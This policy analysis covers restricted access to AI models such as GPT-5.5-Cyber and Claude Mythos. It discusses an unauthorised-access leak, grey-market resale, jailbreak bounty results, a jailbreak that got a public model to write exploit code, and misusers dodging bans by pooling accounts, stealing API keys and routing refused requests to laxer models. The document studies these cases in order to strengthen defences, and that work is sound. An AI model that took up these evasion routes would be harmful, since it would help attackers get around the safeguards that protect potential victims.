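Google's reply suggests that the larger cause may be the store's reliance on reports. Acting on reports will work well against fake bank apps, because the victims are the store's own customers and they complain. A nudify app's customers are satisfied, and the person in the picture may not know which app made it. Without complaints, the store has to search for such apps itself, and it has had little reason to do so until a journalist or city attorney contacts it. An AI developer that waits for complaints about its customers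 would miss similar harms.

The app developers have a similar excuse. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, Eric Zeng, who co-wrote the face-swap audit, blames AI models not designed to avoid this use, as well as app developers and stores that don't take the necessary precautions.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much an app's potential for harm depends on its model. In January people were using it to digitally undress women and children in images on the social network X, at an estimated peak of 6,700 images an hour. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the companies kept both while removing dozens of smaller apps. By April xAI had changed the product, and both versions of the Grok app refused to undress the test pictures. That change may have prevented more abuse than all the removals,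 although nobody has measured the effect of either.

Grok was still available through a third-party app called Uncensored AI, which paid to use the model to generate images. The app produced a topless image from a photograph of a clothed woman. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this and then tightened the moderation settings. Because xAI hosted the model, it could have imposed the stricter settings on every business customer at once.

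## What restricted AI releases have shown so far

Since February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity specialists. These programmes are the most direct evidence on gated access to AI, but each covers only one model under one set of access rules, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had released the same model to everyone.

### OpenAI: thousands of verified users

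OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through their OpenAI representative, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Approved users get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still prohibits them from stealing data, making malware and testing other people's systems without permission.

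In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the company shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and should rely on objective criteria, such as proof of identity. OpenAI also added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in computer security. The highest tier unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can look for flaws in software without seeing its source code. OpenAI at first limited this model to vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers.

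OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses requests about one publicly known software flaw to illustrate the tiers as they stood in May.

| Access level | Who gets it | Response to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Offers help with detecting and fixing the flaw, but won't write an attack |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes a demonstration attack for a test system, but won't run it on a live one |
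| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger verification | Prepares the attack for a live system |

The request to attack a live system specified an internet domain but included no proof that the user owned it. At that level, protection depends mostly on which users OpenAI has admitted and what it notices afterwards.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Someone who jailbreaks the public model (tricks it into answering requests it would normally refuse) may therefore get most of what the gate is supposed to protect. This means that *b*, the share of misuse that the gate stops, depends on how hard the public model is to jailbreak as well as on the vetting, and strict vetting would achieve little if jailbreaking were easy.

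OpenAI's account security rules are looser for organisations than for individuals. An organisation can simply attest that its own login system resists phishing, so OpenAI relies on the organisation's word.

TechInformed describes the monitoring plan OpenAI published in April. Users with more access must accept closer monitoring, sign legal declarations and report abuse. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can block more requests, reduce the user's quota, ask for proof of identity again, move the user to a lower tier or remove access. The steps short of removal are useful because a company that could only ban users might hesitate to act on weak evidence.

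OpenAI sees less of how its models are used when customers have zero data retention or access them through another company's platform, so it may restrict the permissive models in those cases. But the plan also relies on intermediaries to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities that can't run such tools themselves. Each intermediary is another organisation that must protect its access and notice misuse.

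OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, still has tiers.

### Anthropic: from 50 organisations to an open application

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and had written working attacks. Anthropic therefore didn't release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. Press reports often give the total as 40, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) counts roughly 50 initial partners.

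Anthropic chose these organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how much an organisation needs protection, but gives little evidence about whether all its employees can be trusted. Organisations that joined later also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not specify in its announcement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

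Access widened quickly:

| Date in 2026 | New access to Mythos models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, based in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Existing partners can move to Mythos 5, while the public gets a safeguarded version called Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without direct access to the model |
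| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 |
| 30 November | Verified defenders in the US public sector can use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service |

Under the August change, customers of the scanning service receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs from Claude Mythos 5, but can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can give the model instructions directly. Withholding that ability should raise *b* considerably, but customers still learn where the flaws are. That would help an attacker if the code belonged to someone else, so the service's safety depends partly on checking who owns the code.

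In October Anthropic combined Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, and that approved teams can apply for the tier that suits their work. In exchange, they accept closer monitoring (LeMagIT, *Cybersécurité et IA*, 2026). Anthropic had begun with its own short list, and within six months it had a system of applications and tiers much like OpenAI's.

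Both companies also restrict access in biology. OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for that field, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification programme for life scientists who want to apply for Mythos. In June Anthropic planned to remove only the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers, keeping the cybersecurity ones. Matching permissions to profession limits the capabilities one mistaken approval can make available. The record of these programmes will be even harder to interpret than that of the cybersecurity ones, because the worst biological misuse would be extremely rare and years without an incident would be likely with or without restrictions.

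### Two weeks of unauthorised access

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders began using it through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* reports that the group used the model regularly and showed it to Bloomberg, which published the story on 21 April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access at that point. Its members reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access reached beyond the vendor's environment or affected its core systems.

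This breach hardly lowers *b*, because *b* is weighted by harm. But as far as anyone outside the company can tell, that was luck. Criminals who had found the same way in would have had the model for two weeks.

Anthropic also appears to have learned of the breach from Bloomberg rather than from its own monitoring, since its statement refers to "a report claiming unauthorized access". It may have known more than it said. If its monitoring did miss the breach, the absence of other known breaches is weak evidence that there were none, because a group that wanted to attack companies would be unlikely to give a journalist a demonstration.

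David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. A toy calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of organisations. If each one independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during some period, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. Vendors add to *n* even though they aren't on the list of partners.

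Lindner went further and said that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence. The worry is reasonable because China has skilled hackers, but one breach by hobbyists doesn't prove that China got in.

This kind of leak is still much less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cut off the outsiders' access once it knew about them.

### Resale in China

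In June 2026 there were also reports that people in China were getting access to Anthropic's most powerful model, but the better-sourced accounts concern public models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off by using* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found services reselling access to Claude models for as little as 10% of the official price. Their methods for keeping prices low include using stolen credentials and sometimes substituting a different model for the one the customer paid for. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes people in China trying Fable 5, the safeguarded public version of Mythos, soon after its release. Neither account shows anyone reselling the restricted Mythos. Because some sellers substitute models, an advertisement for Mythos would be poor evidence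 that the seller was providing it.

The distinction matters for *b*. Anthropic's block on users in China clearly fails often, but someone who buys access to Fable 5 from a reseller should still encounter its safeguards, because they check each request, whoever sends it. Reselling a verified security account would be worse, because its safeguards are weaker. Scammers in Singapore could rent a man's digital identity for S$2,400, and a verified account might be worth far more to a criminal.

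Resale probably also makes monitoring harder. If a reseller passes hundreds of customers' requests through one account, the developer can't easily tell who asked for what. If the developer bans that account, the customers move to another one.

### A public version of Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, while anyone could use Fable 5, which adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When they detect a request about hacking, or most kinds of request about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to investigate attacks spread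 over many requests.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Outsiders could not judge what had changed since then, but Anthropic did publish some test results. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. A bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that switches off the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial.

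These tests come closest to measuring *b* directly, and they suggest that it is high against people who copy known tricks. They provide less evidence about persistent attackers. The partner's test used single requests, but a real attacker can spread a task over many. The public could also spend more time on attempts than the 1,000 hours of testing. If one in 100,000 users of a service with 200 million users spent an hour looking for a jailbreak, that would add up to 2,000 hours.

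### The export control order

The public version lasted three days. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's identity checks had not been built to establish nationality, and it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

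The US government cited national security when it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

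Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the one exploit could reproduce it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Substitute quality *q* was therefore about 1 for the behaviour in the report, so the shutdown could have prevented very little of it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of these models were publicly available, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

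There is still a case for the order, because a minor jailbreak can be a first step towards a serious one, and the British testers had already made some progress. The government may also have had information that it didn't share. Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

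The shutdown also did not affect all users equally. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or only somewhat stronger in most cases. For a time, some vetted companies still had a model with strong hacking abilities, while ordinary users had lost the version designed to block those abilities.

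On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

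Anthropic's account of the episode mentions no change in misuse while the models were off. The shutdown was a nearly perfect gate, with *b* close to 1 for almost three weeks, but it was a poor test of whether gates reduce misuse. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few attackers would have come to depend on it, and *m*, the share of misuse that runs through the model, must have been tiny. Other strong models also stayed online throughout. Even a careful study would probably have found no effect, and that result would not have shown that gates fail.

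### What the companies count

The announcements of both programmes contain many numbers, but few of them concern misuse.

| Quantity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users admitted | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by April | About 50 organisations in April and 200 in June |
| Applicants refused | No figure | No figure |
| Approved users downgraded or removed | No figure | No figure |
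| Misuse detected among approved users | No figure | No figure |
| Serious flaws found or fixed | Over 3,000 fixed with help from its scanning tool, Codex Security | Over 10,000 found in the first weeks |

The last row measures help to defenders, which is the purpose of the programmes. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that it had probably missed some repairs, and that maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to slow down. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

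The security expert Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he finds it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. Anthropic has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them helps attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to counts of refused applicants or closed accounts. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, *q* was close to 1 from the start and restricting access protected little.

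The published tests are evidence against his view on this point. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox comparison is less conclusive, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

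### The missing comparison

A count of refused applicants would help, but it wouldn't be enough to calculate *b*. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the developer refuses 100, of whom 90 are honest and 10 are attackers. If it accepted 20 other attackers, the gate stopped 10 of 30, or a third. If it accepted only one, the gate stopped 10 of 11. The developer can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't know how many attackers it accepted. Attackers who never applied because of the check also count as stopped, and the developer has no record of them.

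A report of no misuse would also be hard to interpret. If Anthropic found none among 200 organisations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That assumes its monitoring catches every case. If it catches one in five, the limit rises to about 7%, or some 15 organisations.

Developers could measure parts of this directly. They could pay testers to apply with false credentials and publish the share who were approved, much as companies hire people to attack their own networks. They could also have testers with approved accounts simulate misuse harmlessly, and record how many attempts the monitoring detected and how quickly. With both tests, developers could roughly estimate *b* for a given kind of attacker without waiting for real harm.

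Measuring the effect on total harm requires a comparison group. A programme could admit qualified defenders waiting for access in random order, then compare the number of successful attacks on those admitted early and those admitted later. This would estimate how much the programme protects defenders. It wouldn't show how much harm attackers would have done with open access, because nobody can ethically give the model to a random group of attackers.

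The framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks could help with the other half of the formula. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could find the technique. The first score is low when a weaker model can do the same thing, so a low score implies a high *q*. If companies published these scores for serious jailbreaks, outsiders could at least see which gate failures had given attackers something new.

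## Which models misusers use and how fast substitutes catch up

The trusted access programmes are too new to be used to estimate three of the quantities in the formula for gated access: *m*, the share of misuse that would be done with a model if it were open to all; *d*, the share of blocked misusers who switch to something else; and *q*, how good their substitute is. AI developers' threat reports on people they have caught misusing their models contain some evidence on all three.

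### What a developer can see

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks, with 69% seeking help developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The study also scored each account's risk. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

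The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy Claude users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for all kinds of violation in the second half of 2025. Most were presumably unrelated to hacking, but almost nothing about them is public.

All 832 accounts in the study used Claude because Anthropic can't see misuse of anyone else's model. If another thousand hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the study's results would be the same. A developer's own cases therefore can't show what share of misuse involves its models.

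Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in that period, but the only misuse it found of Fable or the Mythos models was one case of distillation. By the end of the period, Fable had been public for only about two months, and Mythos wasn't public at all. The result could mean that the restrictions worked, that most misusers didn't need a stronger model, or both. Opus and the smaller models were enough for serious crimes. In one case, extortionists went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

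Some of these attackers would presumably have used Mythos if they could, while others would have stayed with the cheaper models anyway. The cases therefore include both people the gate diverted and people it never affected, two groups that the formula treats separately.

Investigators who start from the victim can find misuse of any model, but they often can't tell which model was used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped. Google didn't believe the model was its own, Gemini, and didn't name another.

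Malware that consults a model while it runs reveals which one it uses. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to work out which buttons to press on the victim's phone. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* reports at least five malware families that use models such as Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This evidence probably exaggerates the role of hosted models, because a large model won't fit on a victim's phone, and a criminal who writes malware beforehand with a model on their own computer leaves no such trace.

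Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, goes further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, assuming that every attacker uses AI "in some capacity". He may be right, but that phrase covers everything from translating an email to running an entire attack, so his claim doesn't help estimate *m*.

Developers could better estimate how many criminal groups use AI by comparing their lists of the groups they have found. Suppose Anthropic found 40 groups in a year, OpenAI found 50, and 10 were on both lists. If each company's discoveries were independent of the other's, there would be about 40 × 50 / 10 = 200 groups in total. In practice the companies tip each other off, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method would also miss any group that used only open-weight models.

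### Accounts, stolen keys and resellers

Some offenders simply open an account. A single Claude subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used the model to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. A French advertising agency used one account to write for about 70 fake news sites.

Other misusers steal API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a hosted model, with the usage charged to the key's owner. Anthropic describes a hacktivist, meaning a politically motivated hacker, who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. In another case, extortionists used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives the thief free computing and makes the requests appear to come from an honest customer. That customer has already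 passed any identity check at sign-up, so the developer has to notice a change in how the account is used.

Pooling accounts reduces the effect of each ban. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacking group linked to China using software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Another group tried a script that registers premium accounts automatically. A group with accounts at three companies already has substitutes before any of them bans it, so its *d* is close to 1.

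Resellers make it hard to know which model somebody has used. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Conversely, Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling them. One of these requests, to analyse surveillance footage of a single person, came from a customer who was probably linked to the Chinese military and thought they were using Kimi.

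Someone who leaves Claude for a Chinese hosted service may therefore end up using Claude again. In the formula this counts as a leak in the gate, which lowers *b*, the share of misuse the gate stops. An investigator who saw only the customer's side would record it as displacement.

### Criminal services and open-weight models

People who can't manage any of this can buy a ready-made criminal service. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the underground market for such tools matured in 2025, with several products that help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Many of these products depend on ordinary models. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI* reports that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI built for crime, ran on commercial and open-source AI tools. Most offenders can't build their own model, so they rely on established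 ones.

Services of this kind are a good target for enforcement because a developer that identifies the seller's account can cut off all the seller's customers at once, much as a store removes an app for everyone. But the seller can connect the service to another model, and the customers may not notice the difference. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that it has no direct way to prevent criminals from developing their own AI tools.

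Known users of open-weight models were usually discovered because they also used a hosted one. A Chinese military researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The Malian consultant designed the surveillance platform with Claude, and the finished platform runs on local models. Those models were evidently good enough to operate the platform, but the consultant still preferred Claude for the engineering. For the same person, *q* can therefore be close to 1 for one task and well below 1 for another.

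Hardware costs deter some offenders from running large open-weight models, but hackers may be able to avoid them. SecurityBrief reports that an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account, then asked for a larger allowance of graphics chips.

The table shows how little a stricter identity check would do against some of these routes.

| Route | Documented case | Effect of a stricter identity check |
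|---|---|---|
| Own account | Consultant in Mali | The developer learns who the customer is |
| Pool of accounts | Hacking group with accounts at three companies | Each replacement account costs more |
| Stolen key | Hacktivist with 42 targets | None, since the key's owner passes the check |
| Reseller | Relay serving more than a dozen customers | Resellers need people to front for them |
| Criminal service | Xanthorox | The seller needs a front, but the buyers don't |
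| Open-weight model | The finished Malian platform | None |

None of the three companies gives a breakdown of its cases by route, so nobody can say which is most common.

Many offenders combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes an increase in offenders who appeared to use several, and the 2026 report of the same title also describes people using different models at different stages of their work. The best-documented example is a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 fake profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people. A small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers who appeared on video calls, and a third model edited the profile pictures.

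Such divisions of labour matter for *m*. If an operation uses three models and could replace any of them, it would be wrong to attribute all its harm to one. But if the other two are useless without Claude, a third of the harm is too small a share to attribute to Claude.

### What offenders did after a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to several AI models. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also modified the platform to route biology requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. One project the platform served, on altering a mosquito-borne virus, continued to advance. The work could contribute to a vaccine or to a weapon, and Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

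The pattern is similar in other fields. OpenAI describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. By the time Anthropic banned a group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. The Malian platform also survived its designer's ban. In the last two cases the offenders didn't need a substitute, because they kept what Claude had helped them make.

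In other cases, people settled for a second choice. A researcher working on bird flu in mammals could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the researcher gained much less than a stronger model would have provided, which implies a *q* well below 1. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up. Its employees moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. These cases suggest that the nearest substitute for a gated model is often another hosted model, sometimes from the same developer.

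Anthropic's and Google's cases also include people who got some harmful requests past the safeguards, usually by disguising their purpose.

Case reports probably make displacement look more common than it is, since an offender who gives up leaves little to report. But offenders who successfully switch to a model they run at home also go unseen, so the reports could instead understate displacement. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by exchanging encoded identifiers for banned customers, such as payment details, and publishing the share who turned up at another company within three months. That share would be a minimum for *d*, because it would miss people who used new identities or open-weight models.

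### The lag of open-weight models

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. The estimate uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

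This lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first scored 70 in September and an open-weight model scores 70 in December, the lag is three months. The lag depends on the test, and general benchmarks may give a shorter one because all developers train their models to do well on tests that customers compare.

Results can differ widely even among hacking tests. In the best published results that Zhuo and colleagues had found as of early 2026, AI agents solved 55% of the puzzles in one set of hacking challenges, 22% in another, and 12.5% of a set of tasks based on real software flaws. Newer models have since beaten these scores. An open-weight model could match its rivals on one of these tests and be far behind on another.

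Raschka's comparison is also with models that the public can use. A gated model may be months ahead of those, so an open-weight model could take months longer to match it.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure harm, because attackers can try more than once. Suppose a gated model breaks into a certain kind of system 30% of the time and an open-weight model 10% of the time. For an attacker with one attempt, the open-weight model is a third as good, so *q* is 0.33. With ten independent attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% using the gated model and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% using the open-weight model, which raises *q* to 0.67. With 20 attempts, *q* is 0.88.

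Long tasks have the opposite effect, because small differences in reliability compound. If an attack requires ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of attacks, while one that is right 85% of the time completes about 20%. This calculation may become more relevant, since Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that offenders are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. A person who can correct the weaker model's mistakes would narrow the gap.

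A lag still gives a rough value of *q* if we assume that the harm a misuser can do with the best model doubles every *D* months. If the substitute is *L* months behind, then *q* = 2^(−*L*/*D*). Nobody has measured *D*, so the table uses three values, with 6.5 months as the midpoint of Epoch AI's range.

| Time for potential harm to double | *q* with a 3-month lag | *q* with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
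| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 12 months | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These values apply to a developer that keeps releasing better models and always gates the newest one. For a single model that stays behind the same gate, *q* rises towards 1 as the substitutes catch up.

The lag can also be used to check Commey's mathematical model of withholding. At his illustrative rate, 39% of sophisticated adversaries still lack an adequate substitute after a year. If they waited for open-weight models and this took 6.5 months on average, the rate would be about 1.85 a year (12/6.5), and only 16% would still lack one. Commey's figure is more plausible if such groups need several more months to set up a new model, or if the gated model is well ahead of the public ones.

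### How much of the catching up is distillation

Open-weight models may be catching up partly because their developers learn from the closed ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

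Anthropic attributes campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers and gives the scale of five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
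| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. Some exchanges had other purposes, such as answering Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers or grading other models' work. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to them.

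At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A business's software could easily send that many, so volume alone doesn't expose such an account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the other. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the companies rent access from the same intermediaries. Anthropic now requires some account owners to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

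In November, an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These accounts are compatible up to a point, since the largest of several factors could still explain less than half of the progress. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. To settle how much it matters, someone would have to retrain a model such as Alibaba's Qwen without Claude's answers and see how much worse it was.

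Raschka's estimates are weak evidence that distillation helps open-weight models catch up. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best public closed models, twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could staff, money or the priority each company gives to open models. Extraction attempts also come from outside China. Google (2026) reports that private companies around the world frequently try to copy its models.

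How much developers could gain by preventing distillation depends on how much it helps substitutes catch up. If preventing it doubled the lag in cybersecurity from 6.5 to 13 months, and potential harm doubles every year, *q* would fall from 0.69 to 0.47. If distillation contributes little, preventing it would hardly change *q*.

Gating a model can also slow the development of substitutes, which the formula doesn't capture. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against the restricted Mythos models, and Zhipu abandoned its attempt to distill Fable's hacking skills. However, Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model can gain dangerous abilities from a stronger one even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking, because its general reasoning improves. If so, restricting a public model only on dangerous subjects gives limited protection against copying.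 A developer would have to restrict the whole model, which burdens many more honest users.

### Ranges for *m*, *d* and *q*

The ranges below are judgements, because no study has measured any of these quantities for AI. They are weighted by harm and apply to one leading model during roughly its first six months of restricted access.

| Kind of misuse | *m* | *d* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image abuse | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 |
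| Fraud | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Advanced cyberattack | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The threat reports contain little about sexual image abuse, so the first row relies mainly on the marketplace audits. Misuse is spread over many apps and downloadable models, which keeps *m* low. The upper end allows for another product like Grok, which was convenient for a very large number of people because it was built into a social network. In the face-swap audit, 70% of the working apps allowed every test swap, so someone who tried two at random would have about a 91% chance of finding one that did. *d* therefore depends mostly on how many people bother to look. Since many are casual offenders, *d* could be as low as 0.4, close to the share of interviewed burglars who said they would look for another opportunity. *q* is high because existing tools make convincing pictures.

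Fraudsters are more persistent, and their work rarely needs the best model. Anthropic (2025) and OpenAI have both documented romance scams, and Anthropic's example dates from August 2025, when models were much weaker. The dating studio already used a small model for some of its writing. It also had apps, staff and payment systems, so it would almost certainly have replaced Claude instead of closing. The lower end of *q* allows for the possibility that a stronger model persuades more victims or runs a scam with less supervision.

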